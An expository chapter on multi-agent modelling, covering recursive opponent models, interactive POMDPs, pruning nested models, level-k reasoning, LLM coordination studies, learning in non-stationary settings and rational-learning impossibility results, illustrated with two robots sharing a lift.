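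The recursive method always gives an answer, but the answer can depend on how the agent lists the possible actions. Suppose Amber had no record of Blue's trips and gave every destination equal probability. If it listed "up" and "down", Up would get one half and Amber would have no preference between waiting and taking the ramp. If it listed the upper floor, the ground floor and the basement separately, Up would get one third and Amber would take the ramp. If it listed two upper floors and one lower one, Up would get two thirds and Amber would wait. Amber knows equally little about Blue's habits in all three cases, so assigning equal probabilities is not fully neutral.

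The method also requires a lot of computation. With k agents and n actions each, every matrix has nᵏ entries. The scouts' largest matrices have 3² = 9 entries, but the size grows exponentially with the number of agents. The number of matrices also grows with each level, because each matrix has one below it for every other agent. A group of four needs 1 matrix for one level, 4 for two levels, 13 for three and 40 for four. Alternative models of the same agent, such as the two for Scout 2, add more matrices.

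### Beliefs about another agent's beliefs

The matrices cover a single decision. In a longer encounter, Amber also has to revise its model of Blue as it watches Blue act, and to allow for Blue revising its own beliefs. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) presents *interactive POMDPs* for self-interested agents in this position. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state of the world. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each possible state, and the agent updates that belief after every action and observation. An ordinary POMDP treats other agents as noise in the environment.

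In an interactive POMDP, each state combines a physical state s with a model m of the other agent, which can include that agent's own beliefs. Amber's belief b(s, m) is therefore a probability for each pair, such as "the lift is upstairs and Blue wrongly thinks it is broken". After both robots have acted and Amber has made an observation, its new belief is

b′(s′, m′) = β × Σ b(s, m) × P(a_B | m) × T(s′ | s, a) × O_A(o_A | s′, a) × O_B(o_B | s′, a) × τ(m′ | m, a_B, o_B)

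The sum runs over every earlier state and model, every action a_B that Blue could have taken, and every observation o_B that Blue could have made. The letter a stands for the two robots' actions together, and β scales the results so that they add up to 1. The factors have these meanings:

- b(s, m) is Amber's earlier belief in that state and that model of Blue.
- P(a_B | m) is the probability that Blue would take action a_B if the model were right.
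- T is the probability that the robots' actions would turn state s into s′.
- O_A is the probability that Amber would then observe what it did observe.
- O_B is the probability that Blue would make observation o_B.
- τ is 1 if that observation would turn Blue's model m into m′, and 0 if it wouldn't.

The last factor makes the calculation recursive. To find m′, Amber has to work out how Blue would update its beliefs. If Blue is modelling Amber, this includes Blue's estimate of how Amber would update. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) describes each agent's update as invoking the other's one level down, until the recursion reaches the lowest level, which is an ordinary POMDP.

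Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the framework with a game in which two agents face the same two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. An agent gets 10 for opening the door with the prize, −100 for the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. If either agent opens a door, the game puts the tiger behind a random door again, so both agents' earlier evidence is out of date. An agent that listens may also hear a door creak, which is a fairly reliable sign that the other has opened one.

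Suppose Amber has heard one growl from the left and so is 85% sure that the tiger is there. It listens again and hears a second growl from the left, but thinks there was a 20% chance that Blue opened a door in the meantime. If Amber hears no creak, it becomes 97% sure. If it hears a creak from the left-hand door, it is just under 90% sure, because the first growl may no longer count. With one turn left, opening the right-hand door is better than listening only if Amber is more than 90% sure, so it should open that door after silence but not after the creak.

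Using 20% in that calculation treats Blue as noise. Amber could instead model Blue as an agent that ignores Amber and opens a door once it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. Blue would not be that sure after one growl, but would be after two from the same side. Amber can then predict that Blue will only listen on its first two turns and will open a door on its third with probability 0.745. A constant 20% would be far too high for the first two turns and far too low for the third.

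This precision takes a lot of computation. If an agent considers M models at each level, solving an interactive POMDP of depth l requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and depth 3. The problem is PSPACE-hard if the encounter has a fixed length, and undecidable (no program can solve every case) if it has no end.

*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) saves time by assuming that the other agent plans as if everyone could see the full state of the world. The time needed to predict such an agent grows only in proportion to the depth and the number of steps, and the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time. The assumption is reasonable if the other agent has good sensors and precise control of its movements. It would be a poor assumption about Blue if Blue often acted on out-of-date information about the lift.

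Even with unlimited computing power, agents could not all predict each other perfectly. Suppose that Amber wants to join the same queue as Blue, and Blue wants to join a different one. If each could predict the other's choice with certainty and respond to it, they would have to end up in the same queue and in different queues, which is impossible. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this kind of self-reference to the halting problem, where no single program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. An agent that models others to a limited depth may therefore fail to predict an opponent that models more deeply, and adding another level raises that limit without removing it.

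### Expanding only the models that might change the choice

Many of these nested models would not change what the agent does. If Scout 1 had ignored what Scout 2 could see and treated all of Scout 2's actions as equally likely, going high would have been worth 2.67 and going low 2.33. Scout 1 would still have gone high, as it did with the extra matrices.

The pruning algorithm that Vidal and Durfee designed is meant to recognise such cases in advance. The agent starts with only its own matrix and treats every action of the other agents as equally likely. It then considers each model that it could add and estimates what it would gain by adding it:

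gain = payoff of the new choice − payoff of the old choice − cost of the time

The agent calculates both payoffs using the prediction it expects from the added model. If the model wouldn't change the agent's choice, the gain is negative because adding it would only waste time. While any model has a positive expected gain, the agent adds the one with the largest gain and recalculates its choice. The value of time can rise steeply near a deadline, so an agent in a hurry adds fewer models.

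Scout 1 gains nothing by modelling what Scout 2 sees when Scout 2 has a one in ten chance of seeing the high point. If the chance were nine in ten, going low would be worth 4.6 to Scout 1 and going high would still be worth 2. The model would then lead Scout 1 to go low instead of high, a gain of 2.6, so it would be worth adding if the calculation used up less than that gain.

The rule compares choices because an agent that looked only for higher estimated payoffs would avoid information that might lower its estimate. Suppose Amber hears "Up", believes it and expects 10 from waiting. Its past experience suggests that a closer look at Blue would show that Blue says "Up" every day. In that case, waiting is worth only 5.2 and the ramp is worth 6. Looking would lower Amber's estimate of its payoff from 10 to 6, but Amber would then switch to the ramp and be 0.8 better off than if it had not looked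 and had waited.

Under this rule the agent evaluates models one at a time, so it can miss two models that would change its choice only if added together. Vidal and Durfee suggest letting the agent add some models with a slightly negative expected gain, but in their tests they kept the threshold at zero.

The agent also needs to estimate what a model will predict before calculating it. The test program looked this up in a table of strategies from similar situations. To build the table, Vidal and Durfee ran the full method to three or four levels on random situations, usually storing about five results for each of some 3,000 types of situation. Part of the time the agent saves when acting comes from its designers having done much of the calculation beforehand. The table wouldn't help much with an opponent unlike any in it.

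### Four predators and a prey

Vidal and Durfee tested the pruning rule on a pursuit game in which four predators try to surround a prey that moves at random on a grid. Each predator has five possible moves and the prey has four, so a complete matrix has 5⁴ × 4 = 2,500 entries. For each entry, the program has to simulate the position that combination of moves would lead to and evaluate it.

The total time depends on how long the predators spend thinking as well as on how many moves they make. If t is the number of moves before they catch the prey, N the number of matrices calculated for each move, and x the time to calculate one matrix as a fraction of the time to make a move, the total time is approximately

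T = t × (Nx + 1)

The last column gives the total for x = 0.01.

| Method | Matrices (N) | Moves (t) | Total time (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 1 | never caught | – |
| Two levels | 4 | 23.4 | 24.3 |
| Three levels | 13 | 22.4 | 25.3 |
| Four levels | 40 | 17.3 | 24.2 |
| Pruned | 4.2 | 18.5 | 19.3 |
| Greedy (approach the prey, ignore the others) | none | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With the pruned method, the predators need only 1.2 more moves to catch the prey than with four full levels, and they take about a fifth less time in total. They calculate only slightly more matrices than with the two-level method and catch the prey in five fewer moves, so they benefit from choosing which models to examine as well as from examining fewer.

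The best method depends on how fast the predators can think. If x is below about 0.002, thinking takes so little time that using four full levels is quickest. At x = 0.01, pruning is best. Once calculating a matrix takes more than about 30% of the time needed for a move, the greedy predators are quicker than the pruned ones because they spend no time thinking. Vidal and Durfee's formula leaves out the time spent deciding which models to add, so these thresholds make pruning look somewhat better than it is.

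The one-level predators did worse than the greedy ones, which did not model one another. One-level predators expect their partners to move at random, and when all of them did this, they never got next to the prey. A bad model can therefore be worse than none. The third level saved only one move but the fourth saved five, so a designer who stopped at the third level would have missed most of the improvement.

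These predators share a goal. Each gets a higher payoff when the group spreads out around the prey, and none can gain by misleading another. They also use the same function to calculate payoffs, so each predator's models of the others start with the right payoffs. An agent facing a rival would seldom have such accurate models, and the rival could try to exploit whatever the agent had pruned from them.

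### Selfish buyers and sellers

Vidal and Durfee, in *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*, tested agents that had reason to exploit each other. They simulated a market, based on a digital library at the University of Michigan, in which programs buy and sell information services. When a buyer asks for a service, each seller offers a price, and the buyer picks a seller and pays. The buyer learns how good the service is only afterwards, and the seller has no obligation to provide a good one.

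A buyer gains 3q − p from a service of quality q and price p. The service costs the seller q to produce, so the seller gains p − q. Together they gain 2q, which is 16 at quality 8 but only 4 at quality 2, so a buyer that can identify the good sellers finds a much larger synergy. But at a price of 9, a seller of quality 2 makes a profit of 7, while a seller of quality 8 makes only 1. The buyer loses 3 if it buys the quality 2 service at that price.

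The agents had three levels of modelling:

| Level | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learns how satisfied it has been at each price | Learns how much profit each price has brought |
| 1 | Also remembers the quality each seller provided | Predicts buyers' choices and rivals' prices from their past behaviour |
| 2 | Not needed | Assumes that its rivals are at level 1, and works out what they will charge and whom the buyer will choose |

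Vidal and Durfee simulated markets with five buyers and eight sellers each, running every market 100 times with 10,000 sales per run. Level-0 agents don't know that other agents exist. Buyers don't need level 2 because they see all the prices before choosing and don't compete with one another for services.

When all agents were at level 0 and all sellers offered the same quality, the market settled on one price. When quality varied, the price kept changing and sellers of good services lost money. Sellers of poor services profited from buyers who took a high price as a sign of high quality. As more sellers offered poor quality, the average price rose at first.

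A single level-1 seller among level-0 agents gained nothing if every seller offered the same quality, because all of them could learn the one stable price. Its models helped it more as the sellers differed more in quality. It was better than the level-0 sellers at charging high prices for poor services, and its extra profit came largely at the buyers' expense.

When the buyers were also at level 1, they remembered who had cheated them and bought from the sellers they preferred. A level-1 seller then made less profit than a level-0 seller with the same quality and costs but no model of the buyers. The level-1 seller wrongly assumed that buyers still judged services by price, so it charged too much.

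The advantage of level 1 also shrank as more sellers adopted it. In a market with level-0 buyers, once more than four sellers had moved to level 1, a remaining level-0 seller made more profit than a similar level-1 seller. A level-2 seller won most sales against level-1 rivals, even when some of them offered slightly better quality. But Vidal and Durfee gave the level-2 seller perfect models of the other agents, so this result shows how much a correct deeper model could be worth but not how often a seller could learn one.

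The best predictor of how much a level-1 seller would gain was price *volatility*, the fraction of sales at which the price differed from that of the previous sale. A level-0 seller has to try a price to learn how well it works, whereas a level-1 seller can learn from every price that others offer and so needs fewer sales to form a good model. Both have time to learn in a stable market, but only the level-1 seller can learn fast enough in a volatile one.

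The level-1 seller's share of sales rose roughly in proportion to volatility. Volatility is easy to measure, and an agent could use it to judge when modelling is worth considering. To calculate how much it would gain, the agent would also need to know that everyone else was at level 0 and how steep the relationship was, which varied with the mix of agents and the shape of the price distribution.

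In an earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*, Vidal and Durfee described deeper models as usually better, though sometimes barely noticeably so. The later study added that an agent can do better by ignoring a deeper model that is imperfect or provides no useful information.

### How deeply people reason

Behavioural economists often describe people's strategic reasoning with *level-k* models. A level-0 player acts without considering the others, a level-1 player responds to level 0, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. In the related *cognitive hierarchy* model, players assume the others are spread across all the levels below their own.

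Suppose each person in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick at random, their average is 50, so a level-1 player picks 33, a level-2 player 22 and a level-3 player 15. In a cognitive hierarchy model, a level-2 player who thinks half the others are at level 0 and half at level 1 expects an average of about 42 and picks 28. In equilibrium, everyone picks 0. But if most of the group are at level 1, two thirds of the average will be about 22, so a level-2 player who picks 22 will win and a player who picks 0 will lose.

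*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites studies by Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) and by Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) as evidence that people typically reason no deeper than the second level. At that level, a driver considers what another driver expects them to do. If people usually stop there, a robot that deals with them should seldom need more than three levels. It would do worse if, like the player who picks 0, it assumed that everyone reasoned as deeply as possible.

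### Language models with mismatched depths

Researchers have also asked large language models to reason about their partners at different depths. Earlier studies found that deeper reasoning did not always improve results, in either cooperative or competitive tasks. Some attributed this to the models' limited ability, others to overthinking. Mu and colleagues suspected that it happened because partners often reason at incompatible depths.

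In their simplest task, two agents run by the same language model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, each chose A or B in 15 rounds. Both got 5 points if their choices differed and nothing if they matched, so the highest possible score was 75. They started with the same choice, and each could see what its partner had chosen in the previous round. They reasoned as follows:

- Depth 0: the agent takes its partner's last choice as fixed, so it switches.
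- Depth 1: it expects its partner to switch, so it keeps its own choice.
- Depth 2: it expects its partner to keep its choice, so it switches.

Agents coordinate only if one switches its choice and the other doesn't, which happens when their depths differ by one. Two agents at depth 0 both switch and two at depth 1 both keep the same choice, so both pairs fail in every round. An agent at depth 2 does the same as one at depth 0, so its two extra levels of reasoning don't help it with a depth-0 partner.

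Mu and colleagues tried every pairing 30 times on this task and on four others. In a second version of the choosing game, the agents could see how often their partner had picked each option. In two grid games, the agents had to reach their goals without blocking each other, and in an Overcooked kitchen they had to make and deliver soup.

| Task | Depths one apart | Same depth or two apart |
|---|---|---|
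| Choosing, previous round visible (points out of 75) | 75 | 0 |
| Choosing, past totals visible (points out of 75) | 75 | 0 to 22 |
| First grid game (steps, at most 30) | 5.9 to 6.1 | 23.4 to 30 |
| Second, narrower grid game (steps, at most 30) | 7.1 to 8.1 | 29.9 to 30 |
| Overcooked (steps, at most 100) | 44 to 51 | 84 to 100 |

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's depth. It predicts what partners at depths 0, 1 and 2 would each do, counts the wrong predictions for each depth, and responds to the depth with the best record. With partners of fixed depth, it scored 70 to 75 in the choosing games. Two such agents together scored 0, because each kept adjusting to the other in the same way. When the agents chose at random among the depths, favouring those that had predicted well, they averaged 68 in the first choosing game and 64 in the second.

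The mismatch was so harmful partly because each choice had only one right answer. Another version had three options, two of which would work against any given choice by the partner, and used settings that made the language model more erratic. In that version, mismatched pairs scored 35 to 66, and pairs one level apart scored 47 to 74. Matching depths therefore matters less when several actions would work or when the agents are not very consistent.

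All these tasks gave both agents the same reward, so both wanted depths that fitted together. Agents with conflicting interests may not agree on which depths fit. When Blue is going down, Blue and Amber would each like to be one level deeper than the other. If either learned the other's depth, it would have a reason to change its own.

*TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) retested the adaptive agent with a smaller language model, Qwen3-8B. The untrained model averaged 94.7 across three Overcooked kitchens. Matching the partner's depth raised the score by about 4 points, to 98.9. Letting the model see the partner's next action and intention raised it by 23, to 117.7.

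Their own method trains a language model to summarize its partner's likely reasoning internally before it acts. During training, the program compares this summary with the partner's real reasoning. The trained model scored 106.7 in Overcooked without seeing its partner's reasoning. Sivakumaran and colleagues argue that a general sketch of the partner's intentions is often enough and that too much detail can do harm. For example, two cooks sharing a kitchen need to know whether the other wants the pot, but not what the other plans to do the next day.

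They also tested the method on negotiations among six parties with private preferences, a setting closer to Amber's position. The share that ended in a deal rose from 62% to 71%, the trained agent's own score rose from 59.2 to 65.6, and the average score across all parties rose from 54.7 to 59.2. Better modelling thus seems to have helped the group as well as the agent. Sivakumaran and colleagues report that the gains in the deal rate and the agent's own score are statistically significant. But with 100 negotiations per method, a difference of nine deals could easily be due to chance if the two sets were independent.

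Deeper reasoning also requires an agent to keep track of who knows what. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language models a list of four words and asked both to pick the same word without communicating. Each model played a person with a profession. One word suited the first player's profession, one suited the second's, one loosely suited both and one was unrelated to either.

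In one condition, only the first player knew both professions, and both players knew this. The best choice was the word that suited the second player's profession, because the second player couldn't know which words suited the first and could expect the first to allow for that. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the 14 models, made this choice in nearly every game, but most of the others did so in only 20 to 30% of games. The usual mistake was for the first player to pick a word that depended on information the second player didn't have.

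Asking the models to reason step by step or to reflect on their partner's knowledge tended to reduce lucky matches. It led to successful coordination only for the most capable models, because the weaker ones often reasoned about their partner in ways that contradicted the instructions. An agent that confuses what it knows with what its partner knows will carry the mistake into every level of modelling it adds, so it would do better to correct the first level than to add a second.

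### When a shallow model is enough

The argument that agents can usually manage with shallow models is strongest when nobody gains from their mistakes. The predators needed only about four matrices per move, if they chose the right ones, and people seem to coordinate well enough with two levels. An agent can leave out the rest, just as it can leave out other irrelevant information.

In the market, sellers profited from buyers who kept no record of them. Modelling the sellers one level deeper protected the buyers and made a level-1 seller's model useless. How deeply an agent needs to reason therefore depends on the agents it meets. It needs enough depth to predict the ones that would exploit it, and another level helps only if those agents also reason more deeply.

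When a single mistake would be very harmful, agents may do better not to guess what others will do. Mu and colleagues give the example of two drivers on a narrow road who both swerve to the same side to avoid a collision. One of them could escape by reasoning a level deeper, but if both did so, they might swerve to the same side again. A rule that everyone keeps left solves the problem at depth 0, where neither driver has to model the other.

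At the lift, Amber may not know whether Blue is honest or says "Up" every day. Let h be the probability that Blue is honest. Amber averages 5.2 + 2.4h if it believes Blue and 6 if it ignores Blue and takes the ramp, so it should believe Blue if h is above one third. Amber doesn't need to know the exact value of h or the reasoning behind Blue's policy.

Learning for certain which kind of Blue it faces would be worth 0.4 to Amber if h were one half, and at most 0.53, when h is one third. Even that maximum is only a third of the 1.6 that Amber would gain from knowing Blue's destination, so if both take the same effort to learn, Amber should learn the destination.

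## Modelling agents that learn and change

Amber's estimates of Blue's honesty and destination are useful only while Blue keeps behaving as it did when Amber made them. Researchers call an agent's surroundings *non-stationary* when patterns the agent has learned can stop holding.

Sometimes the world changes. If the ramp closes, Amber's record of Blue's habits goes out of date, even though Blue's errands are the same. Agents also come and go. If its firm replaces Blue with another robot, Amber's record describes a robot that has left, and Amber may not notice if the new one looks the same.

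Blue is hardest to model when it learns, because what it learns depends partly on Amber. Suppose Blue has been announcing its destination truthfully, and Amber begins to believe it and act on what it says. This gives Blue a reason to say "Up" every day. If Blue discovers this and starts doing so, Amber's previously correct model of Blue as honest becomes wrong, and Amber does worse than if it had never listened.

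### How a model goes stale

Suppose the lift keeps a log, which Amber has read for 100 days. Blue went up on 40 of them, so Amber takes the ramp. Then Blue's firm wins a customer upstairs, and Blue starts going up on 80% of days. After n more days, the average share of upward trips in the whole log is

(40 + 0.8n) / (100 + n)

This share doesn't pass one half until day 34. Until then, Amber gets 6 on the ramp when waiting would be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, so it loses 2.4 a day, or about 80 in total. If the log had covered 1,000 days, Amber would have taken 334 days to switch. A long record gives a better estimate while Blue stays the same, but it takes longer to correct when Blue changes.

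If Amber counted only the last 20 days, its estimate would reach one half about five days after the change. But 20 days is a small sample, so before the change the estimate would have been above one half by chance about 13% of the time. Amber would have waited on those days and lost 0.8 each time, or 0.1 a day on average.

Without the log, Amber could not have detected this change, because the ramp always gives it 6. To find new synergies, Amber would have to try the lift occasionally. Doing so one day in twenty would lower its average by only 0.04 as long as Blue still went down on 60% of days.

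### Simple models that learn quickly

Vidal and Durfee, whose simulated market showed when nested models pay, also analysed how fast an agent can learn such models. In 1997, Vidal and Durfee, in *Agents Learning about Agents*, used a standard result about how many examples are enough to learn a fixed pattern:

m = (1/ε) × ln(H/γ)

H is the number of candidate models, ε is the highest error the agent will accept, and γ is the highest acceptable probability that it chooses a model with an error above ε.

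Suppose two sellers can each charge 20 prices in 10 market conditions, and there are 20 possible levels of profit. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the formula gives these figures for one seller:

| What the seller has to learn | Possible models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The profit from each of its own prices | 20²⁰⁰ | about 6,000 |
| The rival's price, if it already knows how to respond | 20¹⁰ | about 330 |
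| The profit from each pair of prices, its own and the rival's | 20⁴⁰⁰⁰ | about 120,000 |

The seller can learn a model of its rival much faster than it can learn by trial and error, if it already knows how to respond to each price. If it has to learn that too, it learns faster by ignoring the rival. Vidal and Durfee also prove that deeper models become useless once all the agents behave in fixed ways. If Blue's routine never changes, Amber can replace its reasoning about Blue with a list of what to do in each situation.

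To study agents that haven't settled, Vidal and Durfee treat the best behaviour as a moving target. An agent's error is the probability that it takes the wrong action. In each round, learning multiplies the error by λ, where λ is 0 for an agent that learns everything from one example and 1 for an agent that never learns. The target then moves, which raises the error from e to v + (1 − v)e, where v measures how fast the target moves. After many rounds, the error just after each move settles at

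v / (1 − λ(1 − v))

With λ = 0.6 and v = 0.1, this is 0.22. Learning reduces it to 0.13, and the next move raises it again.

A small extension of the formula shows when a simple model is better than a richer one. Suppose the simple model learns fast (λ = 0.4) but is always wrong in 10% of situations because it leaves something out. The rich model can be right everywhere but learns slowly (λ = 0.8). Their errors are:

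| Speed of the target (v) | Simple model | Rich model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The rich model is better only if v is below about 0.03. Learning faster makes little difference if the target hardly moves, because even a slow learner catches up with it, or if the target moves too fast for any learner to follow. Vidal and Durfee conclude that fast learning helps most in systems that change at a moderate rate.

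### When agents' learning disturbs other agents

In that analysis, v is a fixed number. But if the target moves because other agents are learning, v depends on how much they still have to learn. Vidal and Durfee, in *Predicting the Expected Behavior of Agents that Learn About Agents*, therefore developed the *CLRI framework*, named after four parameters:

- The *change rate* c is the probability that an agent replaces a wrong action with a different one.
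- The *learning rate* l is the probability that it replaces a wrong action with the right one.
- The *retention rate* r is the probability that it keeps a right action.
- The *impact* I is the probability that a change in one agent's action changes which action is best for another.

They redefine v, which they call *volatility*, as the probability that an agent's best action changes between one round and the next. If the agent has k possible actions and its error is now e, its expected error in the next round is

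e′ = 1 − r + v(kr − 1)/(k − 1) + e × [r − l + v(k(l − r) + l − c)/(k − 1)]

In one of their examples, an agent with 20 actions never abandons a right action (r = 1), always changes a wrong one (c = 1) and corrects 30% of its wrong actions in each round (l = 0.3). With v = 0.2, the equation reduces to e′ = 0.2 + 0.545e. Starting at 0.95, the error falls to 0.72, 0.59 and 0.52, and eventually settles at 0.44, so the agent is still wrong nearly half the time even though it keeps learning.

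With two agents and r = 1, the volatility each faces is I × c × e, where c and e are the other agent's. Each agent's mistakes lead it to change its behaviour, which makes the other's behaviour wrong more often. If the agents are identical, their errors die out only if I × c is no greater than l. With l = 0.2 and c = 1, the final error is 0 when I = 0.1, 0.38 when I = 0.3 and 0.68 when I = 0.5. The errors also die out if only one agent has much effect on the other, because the undisturbed agent can settle down and the other can then learn what it does.

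Designers can therefore make agents more predictable by reducing their impact on one another. When Amber and Blue take turns with the lift, this decoupling reduces their impact on each other to zero. The lost shared rides don't count as an error in the CLRI equation, because each robot still chooses the best action available to it.

Vidal and Durfee tested the equation on a simulated market with two learning sellers, and on another team's experiment in which 100 agents learned a convention. In the second case, the equation's final error was within 0.05 of the observed error. But they chose some of the learning parameters by trying values until the results fitted, so these tests are better evidence that the equation can describe such systems than that it can predict them. The equation also treats every action as either right or wrong, so for the two couriers at the narrow crossing, a collision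 would count the same as an unnecessary wait.

### Can rational agents learn to predict each other?

The CLRI agents follow simple learning rules. Perfectly rational agents, even with unlimited time to observe and calculate, may not always learn to predict one another.

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied two players who meet repeatedly without end. Each knows its own payoffs, has beliefs about the other's strategy, updates them by Bayes' rule and chooses its best response. Kalai and Lehrer proved that the players come to predict each other accurately, and that their play approaches an equilibrium, if each player's beliefs contain "a grain of truth", meaning some positive probability, however small, for the strategy the other is really using.

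Suppose Amber and Blue decide every day whether to hold the lift door for each other. Holding lowers a robot's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Each gets 2 if both hold and 0 if neither does, but on any single day each does better by not holding. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose each robot also believes that the other will hold until some unknown day and then stop, but will stop sooner if either of them ever fails to hold. Once one of them has failed, Amber expects Blue never to hold again, so Amber should stop too. Before that, Amber's best response is to hold until just before it expects Blue to stop. Blue already considers this kind of strategy possible. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses this case, which comes from Kalai and Lehrer, to show that the condition can hold.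 The robots learn to predict each other, but if each thinks the other likely to stop soon, they learn to predict that neither will hold the door.

With a wider range of possible strategies, the condition is much harder to meet. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, examined the hope that players with cautious beliefs, which exclude very little, would always learn to predict each other. The obstacle is easiest to see when Amber wants to join the same queue as Blue and Blue wants to join a different one. Consider four premises:

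1. Each robot chooses the best response to its beliefs.
2. The robots' beliefs are equally broad. If one robot allows for a rule, the other allows for it too, and for simple variations such as the same rule with the queues swapped.
3. Each robot can learn to predict any rule that its beliefs allow for.
4. Each robot's beliefs allow for the rule that the other really follows.

Suppose Amber's best response is a rule R, which picks a queue each day based on the record of past days. By premise 4, Blue's beliefs allow for R. By premise 2, Amber's beliefs must then allow for a Blue that works out what R would do and joins the other queue. By premise 3, Amber would learn to predict this Blue, and by premise 1, Amber would then join Blue's queue. But if Amber follows R, it never joins Blue's queue. R therefore can't be its best response, so at least one of the premises is false.

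Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves that in a large class of games, if the players can learn any strategy they anticipate and the sets of anticipated strategies are rich enough, neither player anticipates any of the other's best responses.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) reaches a similar conclusion from uncertainty about payoffs. In the queue game, a robot that chose its queue predictably would lose, so both robots need to choose at random. But a perfectly rational robot does this only if both queues are worth exactly the same to it. If small, random differences in payoff make one queue worth even slightly more, the robot will always choose that one. The other robot can then learn its choice and respond, which gives the first a reason to change. Each robot's attempt to predict the other can therefore lead the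 other to change its behaviour and make the prediction wrong. The share of time in which the predicted probabilities differ substantially from the real ones never shrinks to zero.

The queue game is pure conflict, since one robot gets what it wants only when the other doesn't. Agents that want to coordinate have no such reason to avoid being predicted. Norman (2022) shows that rational learning of an equilibrium is possible in a class of games that includes coordination games, because players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every possible strategy. The theorems therefore give more reason to hope that agents can learn to use a synergy than that they can learn to predict an opponent.

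### Replies to the impossibility results

One approach is to find a set of strategies that includes the best responses to its own members. But if Amber's and Blue's programs each predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) avoids this with an imaginary device, the *reflective oracle*, that both programs can query. A program queries whether another program will produce a certain output with a probability above p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and may return a random answer if it is exactly p.

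Letting the oracle answer randomly removes the paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to go left, and then does the opposite of the answer. No definite answer can be correct. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program goes left with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used such oracles to define a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about the class. Wyeth and colleagues extended this work and proved that Bayesian players in a known repeated game approach an equilibrium. Players who don't know the game also come to respond almost optimally to one another if they use *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs, acts for a while as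 if it were true, and then picks again.

Wyeth and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Nachbar's, because his proof assumes that for every random strategy the players consider, they also consider a deterministic one that takes only actions the random one would take fairly often. Wyeth and colleagues' class of strategies contains random ones with no such counterpart. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either, because Wyeth and colleagues' games don't allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value.

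No robot can have a reflective oracle. A program can approximate one more and more closely but can't compute how close it is. Reaching an equilibrium also doesn't guarantee that agents find a synergy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two agents using Thompson sampling may never cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because always refusing to cooperate is also an equilibrium. Similarly, Amber and Blue could predict each other perfectly and still never hold the door.

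Another reply is to give up perfect rationality, since Foster and Young's argument depends on agents that respond to even the smallest difference. Suppose Amber chooses each queue with a probability proportional to e^value, so that it favours the better queue without always choosing it. If one queue is worth 0.01 more than the other, a perfectly rational Amber chooses it every time, but this Amber chooses it 50.25% of the time. Its average loss is only about 0.005, and Blue can predict its probabilities but can't exploit them much.

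Agents may also manage without fully predicting each other. The Alignment Forum post *fixed points in mortal population games* mentions infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that lets agents use partial models, as another possible answer to the grain of truth problem. With a partial model, Amber might know only that Blue never uses the lift before nine, and predict nothing about later hours.

### Keeping several models and noticing a switch

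In *type-based* methods, an agent starts with a list of policies, called *types*, that the other agent might be following. It gives each type a probability, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as it did when inferring goals, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. This is much faster than learning the other agent's policy from scratch, because the agent only has to recognise one it already knows.

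Suppose Amber considers two types of Blue. An honest Blue says "Up" on only 5% of its trips down, when its plans change at the last minute, and a lying Blue says it on 95% of them. Amber finds out after each trip which way Blue went. Both types say "Up" on trips up, so she can tell them apart only from trips down. Each truthful trip down multiplies the odds that Blue is honest by 19, and each false one divides them by 19. From even odds, one truthful trip down raises the probability of honesty to 0.95. Amber should believe Blue as long as this probability is above about 0.31.

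After ten truthful trips down, Amber is almost certain that Blue is honest. If Blue then starts lying, the first ten lies only bring the odds back to even, and Amber stops believing Blue only after the eleventh. Each lie lowers Amber's payoff by 4, so Amber loses 44 in total. Amber can react faster by assuming a 2% chance before each trip down that Blue has switched type. Its belief in Blue's honesty then never rises above about 0.98. The first lie lowers that belief to about 0.71, so Amber would still trust an honest Blue that changed its plan once. The second lowers it to about 0.11, so Amber stops believing Blue after losing only 8.

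But if Blue lied on every third trip down, Amber would keep believing it, because the two truthful trips in between would restore its trust. Amber would average 6.8, which is better than always taking the ramp but 0.8 less than it would get if Blue never lied. Amber's list of types doesn't include a Blue that lies only some of the time. An agent using types therefore also needs to check whether even the most probable type predicts well.

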